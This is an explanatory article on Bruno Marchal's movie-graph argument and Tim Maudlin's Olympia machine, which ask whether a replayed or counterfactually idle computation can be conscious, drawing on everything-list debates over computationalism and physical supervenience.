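# Bruno Marchal's movie-graph argument on whether replayed computation is conscious

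## What the argument assumes and what it is meant to prove

The movie-graph argument is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind by the Belgian logician Bruno Marchal. In it, a computer runs a conscious mind for a few minutes while someone records every state the computer passes through. The recording then drives the same hardware through the same states again. Marchal imagines the recording as a film of an artificial brain, projected back onto that brain, and asks whether the playback is conscious. He argues that two popular views about the mind together imply that it is, and that this leads to absurdity, so at least one of the views must be rejected.

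The movie-graph argument concerns two claims. Computationalism is the claim that running the right computation is enough for a conscious experience, whatever the machine is made of. Physical supervenience is the claim that two systems that go through exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same conscious experience, if any, over that period.

In his memoir, Marchal (2023), in *The Amoeba's Secret*, dates his discovery of the paradox to 1984. At first he saw in it a serious difficulty for computationalism; by 1986 he had come to read it as an argument against the primacy of matter instead. In January 1987 he joined IRIDIA, an artificial intelligence institute at the Université Libre de Bruxelles, and in 1988 he published the argument in French in the proceedings of a congress in Toulouse. The doctorate took longer. By his account a Brussels panel judged his thesis unacceptable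 in 1995 without hearing him, and he defended a new one at Lille on 2 June 1998. (The Lille text is a concise version of the last part of the Brussels one, according to Marchal (2004), in *Conscience et Mecanisme*, a mailing-list post.)

The movie-graph argument has two main English versions. Marchal (2004), in *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*, sets out the larger argument it belongs to but only sketches the part involving the film. He gives a fuller account in a series of posts from November 2008 to the everything-list, an email list about theories on which all possible worlds exist. He sets up the filmed brain in *MGA 2* (Marchal, 2008) and draws the conclusion in *MGA 3* (Marchal, 2008), where he adds that this is the Toulouse argument and that the American philosopher Tim Maudlin independently reached a similar one in 1989.

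### Saying yes to the doctor

Marchal builds computationalism from three assumptions. He introduces the most important one by imagining a doctor who offers to replace your brain with a digital device that reproduces its workings down to some level of detail. If you say yes, you are betting that at some level, which Marchal calls the substitution level, the swap would make no difference to your experience.

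The substitution level may lie very deep. In Standish (2016), *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*, the doctor offers a more detailed substitute each time the patient refuses: a program that starts from the brain's synaptic weights, then an emulation of every atom in the brain, then a quantum simulation of the particles in the atoms. Anyone who says yes at any point counts as a computationalist. Marchal holds that nobody can know where the level is, but his argument requires only that it exists. He also lets the "brain" include the body, the surroundings, or at the limit the whole Milky Way, provided that a digital machine can emulate all of it.

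Pointing to some bit of biology that the device leaves out is therefore no objection, since the doctor can always copy the brain at a finer level. Somebody who thinks that consciousness needs an ingredient no computer could reproduce at *any* level does disagree with Marchal, but the disagreement is with his premise. The patient must also say yes because he expects the computation itself to preserve his consciousness. A patient who accepts the operation because he expects God to move his soul into the new hardware is not a computationalist in Marchal's sense.

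Marchal also assumes the Church-Turing thesis, which he calls Church's thesis. Under this thesis, all universal digital machines can compute the same functions, and each can emulate any other exactly if we ignore how long it takes. This lets him talk about a computation without saying which machine runs it.

The remaining assumption is arithmetical realism, the view that statements such as "1+1=2" or "this program eventually stops" are true or false independently of you, humanity and the physical universe. If it is a fact of arithmetic that a certain program reaches a certain state at its thousandth step, then in some sense the computation exists with nothing running it. Someone could accept the doctor's offer and still reject that idea. Marchal needs arithmetical realism for what he builds on the clash over the film, but not for the clash itself.

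### Same brain or same activity

Philosophers say that A supervenes on B if there can be no difference in A without some difference in B. Standish's example is speech, which supervenes on the motion of air molecules because "hello" and "hi" have to move the air differently. Most people who think about consciousness accept that it supervenes on something physical, but it is hard to say exactly what.

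Maudlin, in *Computation and Consciousness*, begins with the modest claim that physically identical brains share any mental property that has a purely computational analysis. "Physically identical" here covers the whole brain, including its inactive parts. He then moves to a "somewhat stronger" claim, which is physical supervenience as defined above. It holds that if two systems have the same physical activity over a period, they have the same consciousness over that period. He bases this on the fact that conscious events happen at particular times. For example, Sam has a toothache at 12:05, and Sheila spends five minutes wondering about Fermat's last theorem. Maudlin thinks the natural explanation is that Sam's brain activity at 12:05 determines what Sam feels then. Marchal's formulation adds a location, so that a pain at a given place and time corresponds to a machine state there and then.

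The two claims have different implications for a machine with idle parts, meaning parts that do nothing during a given run but would act if something went differently. In *Re: computationalism and supervenience*, Marchal (2006) retells Maudlin's reasoning using a machine with registers r1 to r67 that one particular run never uses. Removing them before the run starts makes a physically different machine, so the modest claim allows a different experience, or none. Physical supervenience requires the same experience because the activity is unchanged.

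*Conscious Computations*, a philosophy article on the same problem, presents the stronger claim as the form that computationalists generally hold. But the argument from dates supports less than Maudlin concludes from it. Because the toothache happens at 12:05, we should look for its basis in how things are at 12:05, but it doesn't follow that only the *active* parts count. A glass is fragile at 12:05 even if nobody drops it then. Someone who thinks that experience depends on the whole physical state, including idle parts, can date toothaches as precisely as Maudlin does.

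The philosopher Colin Klein writes, "Consciousness supervenes on activity; computation supervenes on structure." If both claims are true as stated, it is hard to see how the right computation could make a system conscious. Klein goes on to argue in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem* that a computationalist can resolve this tension.

### What one run cannot show

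Someone might tie computation to parts that do nothing because of counterfactuals, which are statements about what a machine would have done if its input or some internal state had been different. Standish illustrates them with an AND gate and an OR gate, which give the same result whenever their two inputs agree. *The MGA revisited*, a post in an online discussion group, describes a further variant in which nothing reads the inputs and somebody puts in the result by hand or from a projected film.

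| Inputs | AND gate | OR gate | Device that always outputs a recorded 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three devices output 1 on the input (1,1), so a single run on that input can't show which is which. They compute different functions, but their outputs differ only on other inputs. If we replace every gate in an artificial brain, at every tick of its clock, with a device that outputs whatever the recording has for that gate at that tick, the result is a replay. It matches the original run state for state, and it would go on producing the same states even if the input changed or half the gates had just given the wrong answer.

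Computationalism as stated therefore leaves open whether the replay still counts as "the right computation". According to Standish, a computationalist must grant the same experience to two programs that agree on all their counterfactuals, but computationalism doesn't settle whether two programs that merely pass through the same states have the same experience. Physical supervenience does settle this, because it holds that the same physical activity comes with the same experience.

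An AND gate and an OR gate give the same output for the input (1,1), but their circuits differ, so their physical activity is not exactly the same. Physical supervenience, taken literally, therefore does not apply to such a pair. The argument needs "same activity" to mean the same states at the substitution level, ignoring finer detail. David Nyman raised a version of this worry on the everything-list in 2006, suggesting that consciousness might belong to specific physical activities and not survive a change of hardware. Marchal replied that either a computer can emulate those activities, in which case they belong in the computation and the substitution level was lower than we thought, or it cannot, and computationalism is false. This reply works against Nyman's suggestion if we assume, as the argument does, that a person would survive a digital brain replacement. But it also means that the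 argument tests a version of physical supervenience already adjusted to fit computationalism, which a materialist might not recognise as his own view.

### Seven steps and a gap

The movie-graph argument supports the last of eight steps in Marchal's Universal Dovetailer Argument, which is meant to show that if computationalism is true, physics must follow from the theory of computation. The first seven steps concern what a computationalist should expect to experience next in increasingly strange circumstances.

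In step 1, a machine in Brussels scans you and destroys the original, and a machine in Helsinki rebuilds you from the scan. According to computationalism, you survive this for the same reason that you survive the doctor's operation. Step 2 adds a year's delay before the rebuilding. An outside observer records the delay in his diary, but the diary you carry through the machine doesn't mention it because you have no way to notice it. Marchal defines the third-person and first-person points of view only by what these two diaries record.

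Step 3 uses one scan to rebuild you twice, in Washington and in Moscow. One copy then writes "Washington" in its diary and the other writes "Moscow". So although an outsider can predict everything that will happen, you cannot predict which city you will find yourself in. Marchal calls this first-person indeterminacy. He puts the odds at ½ each for simplicity, but his argument requires that the odds, whatever they are, stay the same under the changes that follow.

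Step 4 delays one of the two reconstructions, and by step 2 that delay cannot matter to you. In step 5, the machine scans you in Brussels without destroying you and builds a copy in Amsterdam. Marchal treats staying in Brussels as being destroyed and rebuilt there with zero delay, which makes this the same case as step 4, so you should give Amsterdam the same odds as before. He admits that this is counterintuitive. The scan resembles a very detailed picture, and it is hard to see why having one taken should make you worry about where you will wake up. A reader who thinks survival depends on the continuity of one particular body will reject this step, though he should probably have refused the doctor as well. Step 6 rebuilds you inside a simulation good enough that you cannot tell for a while, and the odds again stay the same.

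Step 7 introduces the Universal Dovetailer, a program that generates all programs and runs each of them a little at a time. It has to alternate between them because some programs never stop, and a machine that tried to finish one before starting the next would eventually get stuck. No mechanical method can weed out these programs in advance. Suppose there were a mechanical list P₁, P₂, P₃, … of programs that always stop, covering every function such programs can compute. Define g(n) = Pₙ(n) + 1. A program can compute g and always stops, so g must be on the list, say as Pₖ. But then Pₖ(k) = Pₖ(k) + 1, which no number satisfies.

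The dovetailer avoids this problem by working through triples. For every i, j and n, it runs j steps of program i on input n. The triples can be ordered by their sum, with (1,1,1) first, then the three that add up to 4, then the six that add up to 5. Only finitely many triples come before any given one, so the dovetailer eventually runs every step of every computation.

Now suppose that the physical universe contains such a dovetailer and that it runs forever. If computationalism is true, it will produce your present state, at the right substitution level, infinitely many times and with every continuation a program can give it. By the earlier steps, the delays and the fact that these copies are virtual don't change what you should expect. If you are about to drop a pen, what you will see next depends on all those continuations and their relative weights, so physics becomes the study of those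 weights.

It is a large conclusion, and the weights are missing. Among the continuations are some in which the pen turns into a flying pig, and Marchal has to show that these are rare. Standish sketches a candidate measure. He groups together programs that agree, counterfactuals included, on their first k steps, and gives a group α the weight

μ(α) = Σₚ 2^(−ℓ(p)) · uₚ(α),

where ℓ(p) is the length of program p, and uₚ(α) is 1 if p eventually emulates some member of α and 0 otherwise. Short programs count for more. That is a definition, though, and a long way from a derivation of falling pens. In 2008 Marchal still called it an open problem whether classical mechanics comes out in the limit.

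Marchal himself notes that, even given the weights, one could avoid the conclusion if the universe is too small. Anyone can write a dovetailer and start it on an ordinary computer, but Standish points out that the universe might run down before the program reached anything conscious. There would then be no virtual copies for first-person indeterminacy to range over, and the argument would not threaten ordinary physics. Marchal calls a universe big enough to run the whole dovetailer "robust". For practical purposes, Standish requires only a universe big enough for the program to get through every possible human experience.

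Marchal thinks that escaping the argument by assuming a small universe is ad hoc, even "disgraceful", but he grants that logic permits it. Standish tries to make this move harder to accept by linking it to ultrafinitism, the doctrine that there is a largest number. The link seems weak, because one can believe that there is a largest number that anything in a small universe ever computes and still believe that there is no largest number.

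Marchal uses the film in step 8 to answer the objection that the physical universe may be too small to run a universal dovetailer. He concludes that if experience cannot depend on a machine's physical activity, even in a small universe, it must belong to the computation itself. Under arithmetical realism, all computations exist whether or not anything physical runs them, so the result of step 7 holds without a physical dovetailer, whatever the size of the universe.

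The movie-graph argument does not depend on the teleportation thought experiments. A reader who rejects the probabilities in step 3, or who thinks it is hopeless to assign probabilities to a person's possible continuations, can drop the first seven steps and still face the question of whether the replay is conscious, because raising that question requires assuming only computationalism and physical supervenience.

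## How the film argument runs, and the objections to each step

Marchal (2008) begins *MGA 1*, the first of his three posts to the everything-list, with a thought experiment about lucky accidents and introduces the film later. His character Alice has had an artificial brain since a tumour in early childhood. During a maths exam, one of the logic gates in her brain fails to send a bit to the next gate, but a particle from a distant cosmic explosion happens to hit the second gate at the right moment and triggers it anyway. Marchal then lets 2,440 gates break, and finally all of them, for the whole exam, with a particle replacing every missing signal. Alice passes. A last burst repairs her brain, and she tells her mother that she found the problem easy but spotted a trap in it. Marchal asks whether she was a zombie during the exam, meaning someone who behaves exactly like a conscious person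 but experiences nothing.

Marchal thinks his two premises imply that Alice is conscious, because a gate responds to a bit in the same way whether the bit comes from a neighbouring gate or from an exploding star. If the source made a difference to the gates, the substitution level would be wrong. At the right level, every gate goes through the same states as it would in a healthy brain, so by physical supervenience Alice has the same experience.

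Standish accepted this, so long as Alice's output gates still worked. He compared her to a conscious computer that a tornado assembles by chance in a junkyard. Jason Resch, another member of the list, was undecided. He imagined scattering Alice's gates over a field and letting cosmic rays fire each one in the same pattern as before, and he didn't think the field would be conscious. Marchal agreed about the field but denied that it was relevant to Alice, since the rays repair her gates "in a genuine way". This distinction is hard to follow, because once all of Alice's gates are broken, none of them passes anything to any other, and her head differs from the field mainly in how close together the gates are.

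A computationalist can say that lucky Alice is unconscious because, with every gate broken, nothing in her head is computing anything. Kory Heath argued for this on the list with an example in which someone throws a ball at Alice during the exam and she ducks. By stipulation the ball had no effect on any of her neurons, so it is unclear in what sense she was aware of it. Marchal replied that a doctor who replaces a brain makes a bigger physical difference than this, and the patient still says yes. But the doctor's device keeps the connections between the parts, which the cosmic rays do not preserve.

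Heath then considered a case that pointed the other way. A teleporter destroys him without making a copy, but cosmic rays happen to strike the receiver so that an exact duplicate steps out. Heath conceded that the duplicate would be conscious, so perhaps a broken causal chain doesn't matter. But the duplicate's chain breaks before its brain starts running, after which its neurons work normally, whereas Alice's chain breaks at every step. To make the duplicate's case like Alice's, you would have to repeat the lucky teleportation every hour, then every second, until only a stream of random numbers was left. Heath noticed this too, and found it hard to see how random numbers could be conscious.

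Anyone who denies that lucky Alice is conscious has to say when she stopped being conscious, since she surely still is with one broken gate. Stathis Papaioannou adapted an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers to show why the intermediate cases are a problem. Suppose that only the gates for vision break, and the rays send the rest of the brain the signals those gates would have sent. Alice reads the exam paper, answers the questions and believes that she can see, and the parts of her brain that produce this belief work perfectly. If her visual experience has gone, she is partly a zombie and can't tell. Papaioannou himself brought up Anton's syndrome, in which patients go blind without noticing, walk into things and make excuses. But he pointed out that these patients are also deluded, and Alice isn't.

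Heath found partial zombies as baffling as Papaioannou did, but he showed that calling lucky Alice conscious doesn't get rid of them. If the rays trigger every neuron, then no neuron depends on any other, and we can remove them one by one without changing what the rest do. Eventually only the motor neurons are left, and the rays move Alice's body like a puppet. Telmo Menezes had already described this puppet, and Marchal agreed that it is a zombie. So this Alice's consciousness must also fade at some point as the neurons are removed.

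Papaioannou concluded that physical supervenience must be rejected. Heath concluded only that some assumption was wrong, and the case supports no more than that. Each side has a gradual series with experience at one end and none at the other. This is a contradiction only if experience can't fade without the person noticing. Noticing requires a change in some neuron, and the story rules out any such change in the neurons that remain.

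### Filming a dream

Brent Meeker distrusted the whole thought experiment because it relies on luck so improbable that it is practically impossible. The second post removes the need for that luck.

Marchal now has Alice dream that she is talking to a caterpillar on a mushroom. A dreaming brain takes in almost nothing from outside and moves almost no muscles, so there is less to keep track of. Her brain is a network of NOR gates, each of which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 0. The computation depends on how the gates connect and not on where they are, so he flattens the network onto a plane. Some wires cross, but a small arrangement of NOR gates can replace each crossing. He replaces the wires with laser beams and puts the circuit between two glass plates, in a liquid crystal that sends a beam to the next gate whenever light triggers the line between the two gates. He also saves the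 circuit's state at the start of the dream so he can run the same dream again.

Marchal imagines filming, with a high-resolution camera, one run of the circuit that serves as Alice's brain while she dreams. On a later run some of the gates break, and he projects the film onto the circuit at the right scale and speed, so that its light supplies the missing signals, as the cosmic rays did for lucky Alice. If lucky Alice was conscious, dreaming Alice should be too. When all the gates have broken, only a replay remains, with the film projected onto gates that no longer work.

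Heath asked the same question about Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells in which a fixed rule switches each cell on or off according to its neighbours. In his example, a huge run contains creatures any computationalist would call conscious, and the computer stores what every cell did at every tick. It can then play the run back by copying each tick from memory into the grid, without using the rule. Heath compared this to printing the ticks on sheets of paper and flipping through them like a picture book, and he couldn't see why that should produce a second experience of pain. If the computer instead applies the rule to half the cells and looks up the other half, some creature will probably have a brain that is half computed and half replayed. This is another partial zombie, but it doesn't depend on luck. Marchal accepted that the case is equivalent to projecting the film onto part of the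 circuit.

Papaioannou asked what was wrong with calling the looked-up creature conscious, since no observation would count against it. Meeker had already said that he thought the film of Alice's brain was conscious, and he saw no relevant difference in this case either. He argued that even in an ordinary run the cells don't act on each other directly. The processor does the work, so it shouldn't matter whether it calculates a cell's state or looks it up. This is a good point against anyone who thinks the cells do act on each other directly. But in an ordinary run a cell's next state still depends on its neighbours, through the processor, and in the lookup it doesn't. Meeker later agreed with Heath that looking up a stored answer doesn't repeat the calculation that produced it.

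Resch had by now come to believe that the recording isn't conscious. He argued that a string of bits can mean anything, depending on how you read it, and that only the rules of a running machine give the bits a definite meaning. Papaioannou answered that parts of a system can have meaning for each other however outsiders interpret them, just as an English sentence doesn't lose its meaning because an alien could read it in endless other ways. But the parts of a replay don't exchange anything, so it is unclear what one part could mean to another.

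Marchal sided with Resch. He thinks only that his two premises imply a conscious replay, and he finds this so absurd that he sometimes ends the argument here. Others on the list did not find it as absurd. Standish pointed out that nobody has ever seen a film with this much detail, so our intuitions about ordinary films may be worthless. Bruce Kellett made a fuller case in a later exchange that Bruno Marchal (2015) joined. He argued that if the film reproduces the experience perfectly, then a physical film in a physical projector does what the brain did, much as the doctor's device does, and matter has not become redundant.

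Menezes objected that it might be impossible to make the film. Even a dreaming brain interacts with its surroundings, at least through quantum entanglement, and in the extreme case Alice's dream might depend on the state of the whole universe. The film would then have to record the whole universe, including the film itself. Quentin Anciaux replied that if consciousness is a computation, it involves only a finite amount of information, so it can't depend on the whole universe unless the universe is itself a computation, in which case matter is no longer needed to explain consciousness. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because even a finite, computable universe could be unable to contain a complete film of itself. But Menezes was only playing devil's advocate, and Marchal answered that escaping the argument this way would require identifying yourself with the entire quantum multiverse.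 Few materialists will want to accept that.

Meeker gave a more modest version of the objection in *The MGA revisited*. He argued that consciousness is always consciousness *of* something, so the replay isn't conscious in our world because it doesn't interact with it. Marchal lets the surroundings count as part of the brain. Meeker allowed that a simulation of the brain and its surroundings might contain somebody conscious, but that person's brain wouldn't be inert relative to the simulated world, and the result would be less radical.

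### Holes in the film

Marchal wrote the third post for people who still think that a film can dream. The first of its two arguments rests on the principle that if a system doesn't use a part for a certain range of activity, removing that part changes nothing within that range. If ten of a computer's processors never run, the owner can remove them. If Alice isn't going to use neurons X, Y and Z in her exam, a surgeon can remove them beforehand without affecting her answers or, given the two premises, her experience.

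The same applies to the replay, which needs no audience. If we cut a hole in the screen, which here is the sheet of broken gates, everything that enters or leaves that region is the same as before, so for this one run the hole works as well as the missing piece. We can make the hole as big as the screen. Marchal then cuts holes in the film itself, by the same reasoning, until there is no film left and Alice's dream would have to depend on the projection of an empty film.

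Günther Greindl objected to the first removal, that of the screen. In the second post, the film mattered because its light put the gates into the right states. Without the screen there are no gates, and Greindl said that Marchal was simply dropping materialism at this point rather than deriving a contradiction from it. Marchal replied that the projector and the film remain, and that one could project the film into the air. But physical supervenience gave the replay the same experience as the original only because the same gates went through the same states, and light projected into empty air doesn't put any gates into those states.

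The cuts in the film have a similar problem. X, Y and Z do nothing during the exam, but each patch of the film blocks some light and lets some through throughout the projection, so removing it changes the pattern on the screen. The rest of the film stays the same because no part of a film acts on any other, but removing every patch would still leave no picture. The fact that any one part can be removed doesn't generally mean that all of them can, since a person can live without either kidney but not without both.

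Marchal could add the premise that a part contributes to experience only through what it passes on to other parts. Many computationalists would accept this premise. But even in the intact film, no part passes anything on to another, so a computationalist who accepts the premise would never have called the replay conscious.

Anyone who calls the replayed film conscious still has to explain what happens when parts of it are removed. Standish said that if you keep cutting holes in the film, you will eventually have a film of something unconscious, and that at some point along the way the experience has gone. In Heath's version, any region of the stored Game of Life can be filled with zeros before playback, and the creatures will walk around as before, even with zeros where their visual cortex should be. Heath found this convincing as far as it went, but he doubted that many real materialists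 think playing back stored data is enough for consciousness.

Abram Demski asked who decides that a part is unnecessary. In his example, Alice lives alone in a cave, and people throw down bread and water without checking that she eats it. The outside world could do without her, but from her own point of view she is hardly removable. Marchal answered that the parts he removes have no point of view, and that if they had one that mattered, the substitution level would be wrong. Demski accepted that single gates can be swapped for equivalent pieces, but he thought replacing whole regions of the network could remove consciousness, at least by the time the recording had replaced everything.

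Marchal then described an Alice who lectures on astronomy for fifteen minutes with no brain, while a recording of a perfect dream of the lecture drives her muscles. Demski said that she isn't conscious during the lecture because she lacks the right counterfactuals, an objection Marchal answers with Maudlin's Olympia. Demski also said that she would be partly conscious if a recording replaced only part of her brain. Marchal wondered whether she could notice the partial loss, as people notice being drunk. Demski thought not, unless somebody did something the recording didn't cover, in which case it would be much like brain damage. Demski thus accepts the partial loss of consciousness that Papaioannou and Heath could make no sense of.

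Marchal also has a shorter argument that the film isn't conscious, which doesn't depend on making holes in it. Nothing in the film causes anything else in it, just as a cartoon's drawing of a thrown ball doesn't cause its drawing of a broken window. Meeker replied that the frames do have a causal history, which runs back through the camera to Alice's brain. Marchal considers that history a different process from the computation that was supposed to produce the dream, and he seems right. But if the film isn't conscious because it lacks causal relations between its parts, a materialist can say that "physical activity" always included such relations, so the replay never had the same activity as the original. Greindl thought the second post had already refuted this kind of materialism. Demski asked him why, since a materialist who holds this view can deny that a recording is conscious without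 contradiction.

### Pictures beside a railway

The other argument in the third post doesn't involve cutting the film. Marchal imagines a planet without screens, where the audience watches huge frames go past behind a stroboscope. On another planet, people set up the frames along a railway line, each with its own lamp, and passengers on a moving train see 24 frames a second. Since a film doesn't need an audience, the train can be empty. An empty train plays no role, so it can be removed, and so can the lamps. That leaves a row of stationary pictures in the dark. If Alice's dream depends on those pictures, it depends on something in which nothing happens, which is incompatible with physical supervenience.

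A materialist should reject the step from the projector to the railway. In the projector, the frames light the gates one after another. Beside the railway, all the lamps can shine at once, and the frames pass in sequence only relative to the train. Marchal begins by saying that projection is a relative phenomenon. Moving a film past a fixed lamp is indeed equivalent to moving the lamp past a fixed film, but neither is equivalent to keeping both still. Because the physical activity has changed, physical supervenience no longer requires the experience to be the same.

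Demski objected that if Alice's experience is spread out along the track, its moments no longer follow one another in the ordinary way, and only some "time-like" relation can order them. He couldn't find a satisfactory one. Each moment would contain its memories even if the earlier moments had never existed. Perhaps a law has to take each moment to the next, but relativity has no universal clock to determine which moments those are. Marchal replied that he was assuming only computationalism and physical supervenience, not relativity, and conceded that this pointed to "a little weakness" in the railway argument. He added that he would find it merely funny if somebody saved materialism by giving up relativity.

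Meeker blamed the habit of dividing a process into frozen moments. He said that if we suppose the frames preserve everything that matters, we assume that below some level of detail we can ignore causes and consider only states. Because brain processes run in parallel in different places, he also doubted that we could remove the physical connections between moments without changing the experience of time.

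Standish did not think it absurd that a static film could be conscious. Many people picture the universe as a four-dimensional block in which all past and future events exist. Materialists who accept this picture think the block contains conscious people although nothing in it moves, so Standish suggested that a rich enough film could too. Marchal answered that this changes the thesis, since Alice's dream is supposed to happen at a certain place during certain minutes, whereas the film lasts as long as you want. A materialist can also accept the block universe without accepting that the film is conscious, because even in the block, a stretch of time in which a brain is working differs from one in which a film lies in a drawer.

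When Standish retold the argument in 2016, he left out the holes and the train. He removes the whole glass plate at once, on the grounds that it no longer has any effect, then switches off the light, which leaves a moving film. Since motion is relative, he stops the film and has an observer move past it instead. The absurd result is that the film is conscious if and only if somebody is moving relative to it. This version is shorter, but the plate does have an effect in Standish's own description, because the light he switches off is what excites the neurons in it when the film is projected. Kellett had also rejected the conclusion in *The MGA revisited*, where he said that only the states matter and nobody's motion makes any difference. On his view consciousness doesn't depend on an observer, but a motionless film can be conscious, which abandons the link between experience and activity that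 the argument was meant to test.

Standish points out that the film of Alice's dream exists only because Alice had the dream. In his view, running through the same states again neither adds an experience nor attaches the old one to a new time and place. This contradicts physical supervenience, which says that if the original activity came with a dream on Monday, the same activity on Tuesday comes with a dream on Tuesday. Standish has therefore given up that premise as well, although his doubt sounds like a defence of materialism. In the 2015 exchange with Marchal, he said the only case that still bothered him was a recording that arises by chance from the random motion of molecules when nobody ever had the dream. He thought intuition had nothing more to offer on that case.

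## Maudlin's Olympia and how it differs from the film

A computationalist can dismiss the film by saying that a replay doesn't run Alice's program. Maudlin's machine, Olympia, gets around this reply. Named after the automaton in E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman*, Olympia repeats a recorded run about as mechanically as a projector does, but it also has a huge stock of idle machinery that would take over correctly if anything departed from the recording.

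### Three claims that cannot all be true

Maudlin states his claims in terms of Turing machines. Such a machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into cells. A table specifies, for each state and each symbol the machine might read, what it writes, where it moves on the tape and which state it enters next.

Maudlin argues that nobody can hold both a sufficiency condition and a necessity condition for conscious states together with physical supervenience. For a conscious state such as a toothache, the sufficiency condition is that there is a program, a starting tape and a sequence of machine states such that any machine running that program on that tape through that sequence has the toothache while it does so. The necessity condition is that a system can have the toothache only if we can describe it as a Turing machine performing some nontrivial computation.

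Marchal's computationalism requires only the sufficiency condition. Maudlin adds the necessity condition because he thinks the theory would be empty without it. He reasons that if a system with no interesting computational structure could have a toothache, computation could hardly be what makes toothaches possible. Someone who drops this condition can call even Olympia's simplest part conscious, much as Meeker and Kellett accepted a conscious film.

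Maudlin asks how little a machine can physically do while still running the program. In his words, "What is the laziest machine that can be conscious?" He is careful not to rely on the oddness of his machine. He gives no weight to the intuition that a computer made of windmills and old beer cans couldn't feel anything, though critics of computationalism often appeal to it, because he finds it just as hard to understand how impulses in neurons produce a toothache. He doesn't even object to a computer that takes one step every thousand years and lies in pieces between steps.

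### Building the machine

Maudlin starts with Klara, an ordinary machine that runs the toothache program. He imagines it as clockwork, perhaps as large as the solar system, though its construction doesn't matter. Its tape is a row of water troughs, each storing one binary digit by being full or empty. Klara reads a trough by lowering a float into it, and changes it by filling or draining it.

Maudlin next rearranges the troughs into the order in which Klara visits them during one particular run. Klara gets a map of the new positions, so its program still works. Where the run returns to a trough, he puts a second trough at the later place in the row and connects the two with a pipe, so that filling or draining one does the same to the other. *Olympia's Beautiful and Profound Mind* (Scurfield, 2005), a summary written for the everything-list, gives the example of a machine that visits addresses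 0, 1, 2, 1, 2 and 3. The new row has six troughs, with pipes joining the second to the fourth and the third to the fifth. Klara may still do enormous calculations to work out where to go, but on this run it always moves to the next trough on the right.

A far simpler device can make the same changes to the tape. An arm with a hose travels along the row of troughs and fills the ones Klara would have filled. Where Klara would have emptied a trough, the arm hits a rod that pulls out the plug. A barrier keeps the water out of the other troughs.

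The arm would make the same movements over any tape, so at most it computes a constant function, one that gives the same output for every input. (Strictly, this requires the arm to fill or empty every trough, a change Maudlin makes in a footnote. If it leaves a trough alone, the result depends on what was already there.) By the necessity condition, then, the arm alone has no toothache. Standish thinks Maudlin relies on an unstated assumption that Olympia is too simple to be conscious, and Scurfield also appeals to a lack of complexity. But Maudlin states his reason, which is that the arm processes no information, so computationalists must deny by their own theory that it feels anything.

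Jesse Mazer was less sure that the arm is trivial. In an exchange with Bruno Marchal (2009), he pointed out that when the arm fills one trough, a pipe may fill another that the arm reaches only later, and that different programs need different pipes. He suggested defining causal structure by which facts about a run follow from which others, given the laws governing the system, without mentioning what would have happened otherwise. On that definition, the arm and its troughs might have quite a rich structure. However, nothing the arm does depends on the water, so although the pipes preserve which steps used the same address, they don't preserve whatever took Klara from one state to the next.

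Maudlin now adds the missing sensitivity to the tape. He fits a float to each trough and latches it at the level the water should have when the arm arrives. The latch opens as the arm passes, and the float rises or falls only if the water level is wrong. He needs the latches because a pipe may change the level in a trough several times before the arm gets there.

Maudlin numbers the states of the run from 0 to N and builds N + 2 copies of Klara. A block of wood between the gears holds each copy in the state Klara would have reached at one step, with its reading head in that step's trough. A chain connects the block to the float. If the float moves, it pulls out the block and that copy starts running, while another chain stops the arm. The last copy has no float. It waits in state N + 1 to continue the program after the arm reaches the end of the row. Scurfield's six steps would need seven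 copies.

Scurfield's version uses more arms as backups, one for each path the computation could have taken. That turns Olympia into a library of recordings, and a critic could say that this doesn't run the program either. Maudlin's copies are complete working machines, and he needs only one per step and one more to finish.

Maudlin defines Olympia as being in a given state of the program if a running copy of Klara is in that state or if the arm is passing the corresponding trough. On the recorded tape, Olympia goes through the recorded states. On any other tape, the arm acts correctly until it meets a trough whose contents differ from the recording, and then a copy of Klara takes over from the right state. Olympia therefore responds to every tape as the program requires, and Maudlin holds that being programmed is nothing more than this.

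By the sufficiency condition, Olympia has a toothache when it runs on the recorded tape. But during that run no float moves, no chain tightens, and the copies of Klara do nothing. Only the arm, the water and the latches are active. If we disconnect the copies, this activity stays the same, but the machine no longer performs a nontrivial computation and so has no toothache. Physical supervenience doesn't allow two runs with the same physical activity to differ in whether there is a toothache.

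### Two objections to the construction

Maudlin requires a machine's changes of state to be physical activities. This rules out calling a rock's sitting on a table from 12:00 to 12:01 one machine state and its sitting there for the next minute another, because the rock would change state without doing anything. In 1999 a list member named Chris objected that Olympia is a trick of the same kind, since the order of its troughs already contains the history of one run. Marchal replied that any program with a memory contains some of its history, and that Olympia, unlike the rock, would respond correctly to a different input. He conceded that reordering the troughs was a weakness in how Maudlin presented the argument.

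George Levy objected in 2006 that Maudlin must analyse Klara's run before he can simplify it, so the real machine is Olympia plus Maudlin. He compared Maudlin to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that seems to reduce entropy with no increase elsewhere until we count the information it uses. Marchal answered that Olympia needs no help from Maudlin once it exists, because the copies of Klara handle every departure from the recording. Similarly, a patient with an artificial brain doesn't need to know how the factory made its parts. Marchal's answer seems right about the counterfactuals, though Levy could still say that the computation behind the arm's movements happened earlier, in Klara.

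### Blocks, rust and pinball

The bare arm and the complete Olympia don't have exactly the same activity, because only the complete machine has latches to open. Maudlin describes two cases that avoid this difficulty.

In one version, Maudlin hangs a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of every copy of Klara, without letting it touch anything. If a float pulled out a wooden block, the gears would turn slightly, hit the metal and jam. Olympia therefore no longer has the right counterfactuals, so a computationalist must say that the toothache has gone, although the arm, the latches and the floats do exactly what they did before.

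In the other, the chains slowly rust over many runs. Eventually a pull would break them instead of releasing the blocks, and from then on Olympia no longer runs the program. Nothing else happens at that point, because no float pulls on a chain during these runs. Maudlin says that for a computationalist the toothache must suddenly stop. It needn't be sudden if the chains weaken one at a time, since Olympia then loses its correct responses one at a time. Somebody like Demski, who accepts partial consciousness, could say that the toothache fades. But he would still have to explain why it fades when nothing in the activity has changed.

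A computationalist might answer that a change in the counterfactuals is itself a change in the activity. Maudlin replies with a pinball example he got from Kevin Kelly. A ball released at a given place and speed follows a fixed path down the board. If we remove some pins that it never touches, it follows the same path, and a physicist would explain its motion in the same way. A ball released differently might have hit those pins, so the counterfactuals have changed while the process has not. This is a good reason not to count every difference in counterfactuals as a difference in activity, but it doesn't show whether a conscious experience such as a toothache depends only on the process.

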